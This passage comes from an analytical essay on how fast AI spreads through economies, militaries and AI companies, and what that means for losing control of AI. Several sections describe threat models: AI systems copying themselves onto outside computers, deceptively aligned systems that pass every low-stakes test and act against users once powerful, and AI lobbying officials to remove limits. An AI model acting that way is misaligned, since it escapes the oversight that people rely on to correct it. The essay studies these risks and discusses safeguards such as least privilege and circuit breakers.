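Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, and releases rose by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release had not risen in any of the four.

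Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's work and the human work that follows it, so more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with equal weights, output is (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3), where X is the AI's work, H is the human work, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 is calculated from the elasticity as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If H stays the same, doubling X raises output by 21 per cent, and increasing X tenfold raises it by 26 per cent. Increasing X further adds almost nothing. Output can rise well beyond that level only if something raises H as well, such as an AI that people trust to do the reviewing.

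The study probably misses some of the benefit because it does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which never appears in an app store. In McKinsey's survey, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product because they could build it with AI. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they can judge quality only indirectly, and that their estimates may not apply to other industries because software is far ahead of them in using AI.

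### Comparing AI with earlier technologies

The usual benchmark for adoption lags is a 2010 article by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries, they estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the lag was much shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn's figure is easy to misuse because it estimates when a technology arrives in a country, which is closer to measuring access than how far work has been reorganised. By that standard, AI has spread very fast, because people in most countries could access a chatbot within months of its release. AI programming tools have also spread quickly across borders. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent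 of new Python functions in the United States, a modest and shrinking lead over other countries.

Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between when technologies arrived in rich and poor countries had narrowed over two centuries, while the gap in how intensively countries used them had widened. This supports Ding's emphasis on depth of use. It also means that having 1.2 billion weekly users does not show that AI has escaped the usual delay, since the long part of the delay comes after a technology arrives.

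### The American armed forces

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offers commercial AI models to its roughly three million staff. About two months later it said that more than a million people had used the service, though some of them may have tried it only once.

The fullest account of how the U.S. military uses AI, beyond having access to it, is *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler, a former Army aviation officer now at the AI governance research centre GovAI, drew on his own service and on interviews with officials, companies, academics and people with experience in Ukraine. He finds that the military mostly uses AI for narrow jobs, such as processing data for intelligence, targeting and logistics.

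Targeting has changed the most. An official said staff once processed fewer than 100 targets a day, then 1,000 with the Maven system's image recognition, and 5,000 after Anthropic's model Claude was added. In the first 38 days of the war with Iran, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Commanders should reject many of the targets they are offered, but the gap between targets processed and targets struck suggests that finding targets no longer limited the bombing. Steckler adds that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not fundamentally change how America fights, so Maven looks more like a case of regular use than of a reorganised force.

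Steckler sorts the obstacles to wider use into eight groups, with autonomous drones as his main case.

| Barrier | An example from Steckler |
|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-recognition models that fit on a small device perform about 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions |
| Culture | The Army paired Apache helicopters with ageing Shadow drones for about a decade, though some units left the drones behind when they deployed |
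| Bureaucracy | The Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring the Global Hawk drone to pay for a better one |
| Industry | One manufacturer says building drones in America, where weapons makers face limits on Chinese parts, costs 100 times as much |
| Testing | The Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, first flew in 2013, but the Navy could not use it in operations until 2019 |
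| Integration | A warship captain delayed an AI software update in 2024 because he was unsure about using it in combat |
| Oversight | Pilots waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s |

The Apache case closely resembles Horowitz's account of the aircraft carrier, because Army aviators treated the drone as an extra sensor for the helicopter. The shortage of parts and factories fits Ding and Dafoe's argument that armed forces depend on civilian industry. Steckler cites both Horowitz and Ding, so he was looking for such obstacles, but his examples are specific enough to count as evidence.

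Reform can also create barriers to adoption. When the Pentagon moved its AI office into its research and development department, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argued that the move would signal to officers that AI was not ready for real operations and would put new systems through a slower budget process. Officials said the move would not add layers of review.

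War removes some of the delay. Ukraine cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. The United States also had one quick success with LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Its maker, which may have as few as 15 employees, won a contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later. But Ukraine, the country with the strongest reason to automate its drones, still needed to train more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. The machines must therefore lack some necessary abilities, and institutional resistance cannot fully explain slow adoption.

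Drones are also a hard case, as Steckler says. They have to carry their own computers and batteries, survive jamming and find their way through smoke. Software that runs in an office avoids most of these problems, so the armed forces could adopt AI for planning or hacking years before they have large numbers of autonomous drones.

### China's targets

The Chinese central government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The plan defines this rate loosely. If officials count phones that come with an AI assistant, they could meet the targets without much change in how people work.

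The state's internet information centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36.5 per cent of the population. This count predates the plan, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging it. It also measures consumer use, which Ding already treated as an exception to China's diffusion deficit. To show that China had overcome the deficit, researchers would need evidence that large numbers of ordinary firms had reorganised and become more productive. Victor Seow's warning that states exaggerate their success applies here, particularly to local officials with percentage targets to meet.

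### Whether AI must follow electricity's path

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main argument that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* also counts electricity and the internet as normal, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They describe what limits the speed of each stage, from research to widespread use. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. Companies struggle to turn an impressive model into a reliable product. Users take time to learn what the product is good for, and organisations, laws and habits change even more slowly.

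In their view, slow adoption can also slow invention. Developers have already trained their models on much of the internet, so further progress will increasingly require AI to learn from practice. Where mistakes have serious consequences, a system can't get much practice until it is fairly safe. Self-driving cars improved this way over more than two decades, because each improvement let them drive in slightly harder conditions and collect slightly better data.

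"AI as Normal Technology" draws much of its evidence about adoption from high-stakes decisions. Most of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether someone will commit another crime, relied on decades-old statistical methods. A tool for detecting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, thinks predictions of slow adoption focus on the wrong users. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some institutions will hold out for years but argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace. While hospitals were deliberating over sepsis software, doctors began typing treatment plans into ChatGPT. The project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It also points to the chatbot Grok, which called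 itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people kept asking it questions.

The doctors' use of AI is a good counterexample to the claim that safety worries keep AI out of serious work, but it does not show that patients got better or that hospitals treated more of them. The project replies that hours of use are a poor guide to AI's importance, because an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session. That is true of some decisions, but total economic output depends on cautious firms as well as bold ones. If firms that produce a tenth of a country's output doubled their production and the rest stayed the same, total output would rise by only 10 per cent.

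Military power may depend more on a few early adopters, such as a hacking unit, than on the average user. The AI Futures Project bases most of its case on adoption by governments, armed forces and the AI companies themselves, which can use their own AI without waiting for slow customers. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about average productivity even if the project is also right about a few decisive users.

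The two sides also disagree about how easily AI fits into existing work. The AI Futures Project calls AI "near-trivial to integrate" because people can consult it as they would an assistant. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, go a little further. According to Mediasat, they read a user's existing email and calendar, browse websites on their own computer and sign in to accounts, so nobody has to rebuild those services for them. The user still has to confirm every payment. Agents may therefore remove much of the technical work of adoption, but people still have to check the results, and according to Demirer and colleagues, checking uses up most of the gain. Agents are also expensive to run, and about 20 per cent of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their use of AI.

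The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explains slow uptake differently. In essays published in 2025, he argued that if models had the abilities of human workers, companies would adopt them very quickly. A new employee needs months to learn the business, whereas an AI worker could read all the firm's documents in minutes, and the firm could copy it once it was good at the job. He concludes that firms hold back mainly because today's models lack important abilities, above all the ability to keep learning at work.

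Patel's argument underrates obstacles unrelated to skill. Even a brilliant surgeon needs a licence, and a hospital wants to know who is liable when something goes wrong. But the example of the Ukrainian pilots supports his argument, which is awkward for Horowitz and Kahn. If adoption is slow because models lack certain abilities, then the slow adoption of 2026 is a poor guide to what will happen once a model has them. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect the delay to continue even with much better models. They explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

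If Patel is right, a better model should help firms finish noticeably more work within months, even if they change nothing else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gains should come mostly in firms that have redesigned their work, and should keep growing there even while the model stays the same. The software evidence is mixed so far. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 per cent, so the tools' ability matters, but most of each generation's effect disappeared before the release stage.

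If the boldest adopters determine how fast AI spreads, they should take customers from cautious rivals or force them to copy, and researchers could see this in market shares before it appeared in national productivity. If agents lower the cost of their own adoption, small firms should gain the most, because they have no technical staff to install them. In surveys from the first half of 2026, however, AI use grew mainly in firms with at least 20 employees, and the scaling of agents rose only in large organisations. That could change as agents become cheaper, and a rapid rise among the smallest firms would be one of the earliest signs that AI was no longer spreading the way electricity did.

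## What the theories say and do not say about losing control of AI

The adoption theories may not rebut the fear of losing control of AI, and the simplest reason would be that Ding and Horowitz were explaining something else. The table lists the main texts, the outcome each explains and how far each addresses loss of control.

| Text | Outcome it explains | Loss of control | Argument about it |
|---|---|---|---|
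| Ding, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) | Which country becomes the leading economy | Not part of the theory | None in the theory |
| Horowitz, *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) | Which armed forces adopt an innovation, and how power shifts as a result | Not part of the theory | None in the theory |
| Horowitz, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) | How narrow AI may change the military balance | AGI is outside its main subject | Its brief argument about AGI concerns whether one country could keep a lead |
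| Ding and Dafoe, *Engines of power* (2023) | How a general-purpose technology changes military effectiveness | Notes that some AI systems can act autonomously | None in its conclusions about AI |
| Horowitz and Kahn, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025) | Which country will benefit most from AI | Mentions a fear that superintelligence threatens human existence | Superintelligence is probably not imminent |

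Horowitz and Kahn quote Jill Tokuda, a member of Congress from Hawaii, who in June 2025 called artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats people face. They use her remark to illustrate how seriously Washington takes AGI, and they answer it only with their forecast, which gives no reason to think people could control such a system if one appeared. The article does recommend training public employees about risks such as automation bias, the tendency to overestimate how accurate AI is, and supporting university research that includes work on AI safety. Both would help people supervise AI, though Horowitz and Kahn propose them to help America adopt AI well and keep its lead.

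Ding and Dafoe define military effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power. They assume this power will serve the state that paid for it, which was reasonable for searchlights and telephones.

### A loss that relative power does not measure

Suppose two states hold 60 and 40 units of power, and each loses nine tenths of its power to AI systems that no one can direct. The first state now has 6 units and the second has 4, so the first still has 60 per cent of their combined power. Someone studying the balance between the two states would find no change, although the AI systems now hold 90 of the original 100 units.

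If only the first state lost nine tenths of its power, the loss would show up in its share, which would fall from 60 to 13 per cent because it would have 6 units against its rival's 40. But this would look like an ordinary decline, like one caused by losing a war or falling behind in adopting a technology.

The usual measures of adoption might miss a loss of control. Researchers track how many firms use AI, how much each worker produces or how many military units have a working system. All of these could keep rising while officials lost the ability to direct the systems, because the factories would still produce goods and the drones would still fly. Ding's main measure, total factor productivity, isn't purely relative, since it can rise or fall in every country at once. But it tracks how much an economy produces, not who decides what to produce.

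The theories can leave this out without being wrong, since someone can explain which navies mastered the aircraft carrier without also explaining mutinies. But the omission limits what their historical evidence can show. Electrical equipment, cotton mills and aircraft carriers could not act on aims of their own, so they provide no evidence about what happens when a machine can.

### Where adoption enters the argument

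The fear of losing control rests on four premises:

1. Developers build AI systems that can outmanoeuvre the people supervising them, at least in some important kinds of work.
2. At least one of these systems pursues a goal that nobody intended.
3. The system gains access to the means of doing great harm, such as computers, money, weapons or people willing to follow its instructions.
4. People fail to correct it, because they notice too late, cannot stop it or depend on it too much to switch it off.

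Adoption only indirectly affects whether developers can build such systems. Customers fund research, and their use of a product can show developers how to improve it. Unintended goals can appear during training, before there are any customers. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it went in circles, hitting the same targets for points. The program could go wrong in this way without caring about anything, so Lindsay's argument that machines have no commitments does not rule out the second premise.

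Adoption matters much more for access. An army that lets AI direct its drones has given it weapons, and a bank that lets AI make payments has given it money. But even without being adopted, a system could use the computers its developer gave it or break into other people's.

Adoption can make AI easier or harder to correct. People who use AI widely learn how it fails, but they also come to depend on it, and a government may hesitate to switch off a system that keeps the electricity grid running. One party can also have control when another does not. A pilot may lose control of one drone while the commander can still ground the whole fleet, and a company may keep control of its AI while the government that relies on that AI has none.

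Failures also differ in size. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses "deviation" for events that cause some harm but fall below the level of economic damage that American agencies treat as a national event. It uses "bounded" loss of control for events that cause great damage and are difficult but possible to contain. People who expect slow adoption to keep AI safe hope that nearly all early failures will be deviations, and that institutions will learn enough from them to prevent anything worse.

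People could lose control of an AI system in three ways, depending on how the system gains access. One is through the company that built it. The company may use the system to write code, run experiments and train its successor, as the fictional company in *AI 2027* does. The system then has a great deal of computing power and access to the company's files before anyone else has adopted it.

A system could also take what it needs without anyone's consent, by copying itself to outside computers or hacking into them. This requires many connected computers, but their owners need not have adopted AI.

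The remaining route to losing control is through adoption itself. Governments, companies and armed forces give AI access and authority because it is useful, and later find they cannot withdraw them. Aschenbrenner, for example, expects armies to stop keeping people in the loop for fear of losing to armies that already have.

Every route to losing control of AI arguably involves adoption in a broad sense. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025), in *AI going rogue*, a review of the assumptions behind fears of existential risk from AI, call for more attention to how society embeds AI, which they regard as a prerequisite for any future it might bring. A developer that uses its own model has embedded it in at least one organisation. But the evidence that adoption is slow does not cover this kind of use. The long delays occur in hospitals, banks and armies, whereas a developer can use a new model as soon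 as training ends.

Invented figures can illustrate how much slow uptake could reduce the total risk. Suppose the risk of losing control is 2 per cent inside a developer, 2 per cent through a system that takes access without consent, and 6 per cent through adoption. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing control in at least one of the three ways is 1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.94), or 9.7 per cent.

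| Effect of slow uptake | Inside a developer | Without consent | Through adoption | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 6% | 9.7% |
| Halves the risk through adoption | 2% | 2% | 3% | 6.8% |
| Removes the risk through adoption | 2% | 2% | 0% | 4.0% |

Slow uptake helps in this example because most of the risk comes through adoption. If the figures were 5, 5 and 1 per cent, halving the last one would reduce the total only from 10.7 to 10.2 per cent.

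The three risks may not be independent, because training methods that often produced unintended goals would increase all of them. In an extreme case, the two smaller risks might occur only in futures where control is also lost through adoption. The total risk would then be 6 per cent, and halving the risk through adoption could lower the total to 3 per cent. Slow uptake would reduce the total risk by more than the table shows, but the dangers that do not depend on adoption would remain.

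Slow uptake would not necessarily halve the risk from adoption either. It leaves more time to fix faults, but people find many faults only by using a system. A hospital that waits ten years to use AI avoids ten years of failures, but it also misses most of what it would have learned from them. It may then install a much more capable system with no more experience than it had at the start. Slow adoption is most likely to help if institutions use AI early for minor tasks and give it important ones later.

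### Limiting what AI can do

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of gradual adoption, and they offer the most developed rebuttal to the fear of losing control. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes capability from power, and defines power as the ability to change one's environment. It describes the fear as having two steps, in which growing capability gives AI more power, and more power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on aligning AI's goals with its makers' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor want to limit the power AI gets, and they think people can do so even though AI will probably keep becoming more capable.

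For instance, a company might have an AI system that could run all its finances but let it only prepare small payments from one account. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a program only the access it needs. A simpler program could check each payment, and a circuit breaker could stop the system after an unusual number of transfers. Staff could review its records every month and reverse mistakes. These are ordinary methods from computer security and safety engineering, and none of them requires the AI to have good goals.

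They do not want a person to approve every decision, because that person would probably end up approving everything without looking, or the company using the AI would lose business to a less careful rival. They expect many people's jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising the results, much as many factory workers now monitor machines.

They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. Computers beat people at chess because it rewards very fast calculation, but few important tasks do, in their view. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If a system can't persuade its supervisors to give it more access, its power is much easier to limit.

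Finally, they think institutions will test AI on less important work before trusting it with more important work. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put such a machine in charge of a factory. A system that takes orders too literally should therefore fail while the stakes are low.

Readers disagree about how much of this argument depends on slow adoption. Paul Ohm (2026), in a favourable review for the law journal Jotwell, takes the essay to mean that AI must spread much further before it could cause a catastrophe. The essay partly supports him, saying that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. But in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic argument, which is about obstacles to adoption, overlaps very little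 with their safety argument, which is that people can control AI without aligning it and that doing so is not especially hard. They say that someone can consistently accept one argument and reject the other. The best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly therefore do not rely on slowness alone to make it safe.

### Which parts of the argument need slow adoption

A company could restrict an AI system's access from the first day of use if it accepted a less useful system, so this safeguard does not require slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that people will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs without supervision, but they expect the consequences of errors to restrain them. They cite self-driving cars as evidence. Waymo was cautious and became the safety leader, while regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, its more aggressive competitor, and Uber had to sell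 its self-driving unit after a poor safety record. These examples are encouraging, but they come from an industry where a crash is easy to see and to blame on someone.

Their own counterexample is social media. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies suffered less for neglecting safety, and regulators were slow to act. They also say that AI would be harder to regulate if it spread too fast for officials to keep up. This part of the argument does depend on slow adoption and on failures that people can trace to their cause.

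They use nuclear power to explain why countries might not compete by lowering safety standards. The worst effects of a reactor accident fall mainly on the country that owns the reactor, so its government has reason to be careful. The comparison works for many AI accidents, such as a fault in a hospital's AI system, but less well for loss of control, since a system that had copied itself onto computers abroad would not be a local problem.

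Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and unusual pressures, so their case does not cover the armed forces discussed by Horowitz and by Ding and Dafoe. A military safeguard can also be a barrier to adoption. Steckler counted the long wait for permission to fire among the obstacles to using drones, but someone worried about losing control might want to keep that delay.

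The AI Futures Project expects that once an AI company has a superintelligent system, the system could help remove obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Capability would then be a way to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that an AI cannot remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. This is true of a missing password or a locked door, but less clearly so of a limit that depends on an official's decision. They also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

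#### Whether people with AI can keep up

A 2026 reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because any improvement in AI also improves the team of person and machine. The team can therefore never fall behind, however little the person contributes. The essay's example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who promoted teams of humans and computers after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. As late as 2017, he argued that such teams could beat the best computer playing alone. According to the essay, the human had stopped adding anything to the team's play by about 2013.

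Narayanan and Kapoor already accept this about chess and attribute it to speed. The reply therefore turns to work in which speed is not the main limit, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, where it says the AI system AlphaFold raised accuracy from about 40 per cent to about 90 per cent. It also says that the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test because it concerns acts against a person's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think that persuading people to give a £20 bonus to charity is enough evidence, since people often give to charity anyway.

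They also argue that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale. The AI Futures Project responds with a humorous 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a person. A long, thin snake may be hard to compare with a human, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger. This is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence makes no sense, but it does not refute the more useful point that a very capable system has little power if nobody gives it access and it cannot get access by itself.

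The claim that people with AI can keep up with AI also assumes that they have adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor put their main defences outside the AI model, in better network security, stronger infrastructure and screening for dangerous biological materials. They point out that Google already uses language models to find flaws in widely used software. But hospitals and water companies need good defences too, and such institutions adopt technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in their guide that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

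Slow adoption therefore weakens this part of the argument. If developers and hackers adopt new AI immediately while most defenders take decades, the gap between attack and defence will grow. Suppliers can reduce that gap by updating software for millions of customers at the same time, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience. Both measures require defenders to adopt AI faster than the pair's economic argument implies they will.

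#### What gradual testing can find

Testing AI on minor work before giving it more authority depends on gradual adoption, and it works well against ordinary faults. Suppose a system makes a serious error in 1 per cent of its tasks, whatever the stakes. Over 300 trials, its owner has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of discovering the problem.

Now suppose the system is deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its makers' goals in minor tasks but acts against its users once it has enough power to succeed. It will pass all 300 trials and would also pass 3,000. Extra years of minor work would give its owner more confidence without making the system safer.

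Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and point out that the people testing an AI have advantages over it. They can examine its internal workings, use other AI systems to look for deception, and rely on several layers of protection. If these methods work well enough, a developer could catch a deceptive system before releasing it. Slow adoption helps against deception only if researchers use the extra time to improve testing.

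#### Speculative risks and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that more research could settle whether it is. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. Early in 2025, astronomers estimated that YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is different because it depends on decisions nobody has made yet, so more observation will not reveal whether it will happen.

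*AI is Not Normal Technology* puts AI closer to nuclear war. Both comparisons fit part of the problem. Researchers might find out whether a particular training method tends to produce dangerous goals, but they could not find out in advance how much authority a general or a company director will give the resulting system. Calling a risk speculative is also a weak reason to put off dealing with it. Astronomers could wait for better measurements of YR4 because they expected to have them years before the asteroid could arrive. With AI, the decisive evidence might come after people had lost control.

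Ohm argues that the burden of proof lies with those who say AI will be unlike any earlier technology. This is a sensible starting point for claims about the speed of adoption, because there is evidence from many past technologies. It is less helpful for claims about loss of control, because there is so little historical evidence. Assigning the burden of proof also does not settle how much a society should spend on precautions while the question remains open.

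### Studying adoption and control together

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Engines of power*, takes both slow adoption and loss of control seriously. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2022), a chapter of The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, describes AI as a general-purpose technology, an information technology and an intelligence technology, treating each roughly as a special case of the one before. Electricity is a useful comparison for AI as a general-purpose technology, but understanding how AI could escape control also requires considering its ability to make decisions.

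Dafoe lists the control of advanced AI among four groups of extreme risks. The others are growing inequality and authoritarianism, war between great powers, and competition that forces people to give up things they value, including safety. He thinks it is often a mistake to present research on different AI risks as conflicting. He makes this point about AI ethics and existential safety, but his own work suggests he would say the same about adoption and control.

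In his chapter, he expects AI to change politics and the economy faster than most earlier general-purpose technologies did, whereas *Engines of power* emphasises a long delay. The chapter also cites a 2021 survey in which researchers gave a better than even chance of broadly human-level AI by 2060. The electricity timetable that Ding and Dafoe used gives roughly the same date for AI's full military effect. If both forecasts were right, armed forces would finish adapting to the AI of the 2010s at about the time a far more capable kind arrived. If human-level AI arrived earlier, they would have to handle the new systems before they had learned to manage the old ones.

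Another chapter of the handbook, *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel 2023), also combines the two views. Garfinkel accepts the usual lesson about gradual change, but argues that AI could bring unusually profound change if it replaced human labour in most kinds of work. He compares this with the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Dafoe adds that technological change over the past two centuries was good for workers and liberal institutions partly because the new technologies depended on them, whereas AI might not.

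Losing control need not involve a single superintelligent system either. An essay published by the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre, describes the economist Robin Hanson's scenario in which machine agents displace people from the economy without any particular moment when a superintelligence takes over. It contrasts this with the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for many AI services, each superhuman at a narrow job, which he thinks would be easier to make safe. Both scenarios involve a great deal of adoption, and its speed would not tell us which one we were entering.

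Dafoe suggests that readers who find it hard to imagine an AI out of control start with corporations, political parties and armies. People have always struggled to keep powerful organisations working for them, and their solutions sometimes fail. A government may buy its army excellent weapons, reorganise it and train it well, and the officers may still stage a coup. Under Horowitz's theory, the army's adoption of the weapons would correctly count as successful. To judge whether a coup was likely, one would need to know who appointed the officers, who paid them and whether the soldiers would obey an order to return to barracks. For military AI, the corresponding evidence would include who can change a system's instructions, how often operators overrule it, and whether the force can still fight with it switched off.

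## Risks that arise inside AI companies before wider adoption

The adoption theories help explain why an AI company can reorganise its own work around a new model long before its customers do. Ding thinks a shortage of engineers delays the spread of a new technology, but an AI company already employs many of the people who understand AI best. In Horowitz's terms, it has plenty of money and is too young to have many senior staff whose careers depend on older methods. Most of its work happens on computers, so AI agents can read its code, its experimental results and much of its staff's discussion. Its managers can grant this access on their own authority, whereas a hospital would have to consider regulators, insurers and suppliers.

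The company also avoids the coordination problem that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg described, because it both makes and uses the technology. If its researchers find that a model is bad at spotting mistakes in experiments, their colleagues can train the next model to do better, and the company gets the whole benefit. The theories therefore give good reasons to expect fast adoption inside AI companies even if the rest of the economy takes decades.

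Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems before or without public release. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses an OpenAI chart of its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents, which rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that the steep rise in late July began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. In the Census Bureau's survey, by contrast, the share of American firms using AI barely changed between December 2025 and May 2026. Spending shows how heavily researchers used the agents but not how much more they discovered, and a more expensive model would also have raised the bill.

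AI companies still face some of the limits that slow down other firms. As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the rest takes. If writing code took half of a team's time and AI made it ten times faster, the whole job would go 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. Demirer and colleagues found a similar obstacle in ordinary software development. An AI company can respond sooner than most by having a model review the code, but it would then lose a check where a person might have noticed something wrong.

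### How much of its research Anthropic hands to Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its internal use of AI. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0, meaning no use of AI, to AL5, meaning full automation.

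Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels in between. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above. None of it had reached AL5, where an AI would identify a problem, work out and test a solution, and put it into use by itself.

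The 26 per cent is a share of the work and doesn't show how much faster Anthropic is progressing. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of the staff's time and now take none, the same staff would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to supervise Claude and experiments still need computing power.

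The share is also uncertain. Anthropic worked it out from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. An overgenerous AI judge would inflate the figure. The figure would also mean less if Claude led many small repairs but few of the most important experiments. Still, if Anthropic used the same method throughout, only a very large error could account for the whole rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent.

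The absence of fully autonomous AI work is only limited reassurance. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR objected that Anthropic's argument didn't consider that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR also warned that staff surveys about this speedup are hard to calibrate.

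METR later had extensive access to Anthropic while preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Secrecy that protects a company's lead thus makes it harder for outsiders to judge how quickly the company is moving.

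### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can help researchers find still better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when this feedback loop would lead to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps getting faster without more people or computing power. The loop has to be strong enough to overcome the tendency for new ideas to get harder to find. Fully automating AI research would not guarantee this acceleration.

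Their condition is that three numbers, multiplied together, come to more than one:

1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have been tripling each year, which makes this number 1.
2. The second number, r, is the proportional increase in research effort from an AI that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.
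3. The third is how strongly algorithmic efficiency raises that score. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.

The condition is therefore 1 × r × 6.5 > 1, so r must be more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, the upgrade would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

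Nobody has measured r directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 ÷ 16). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

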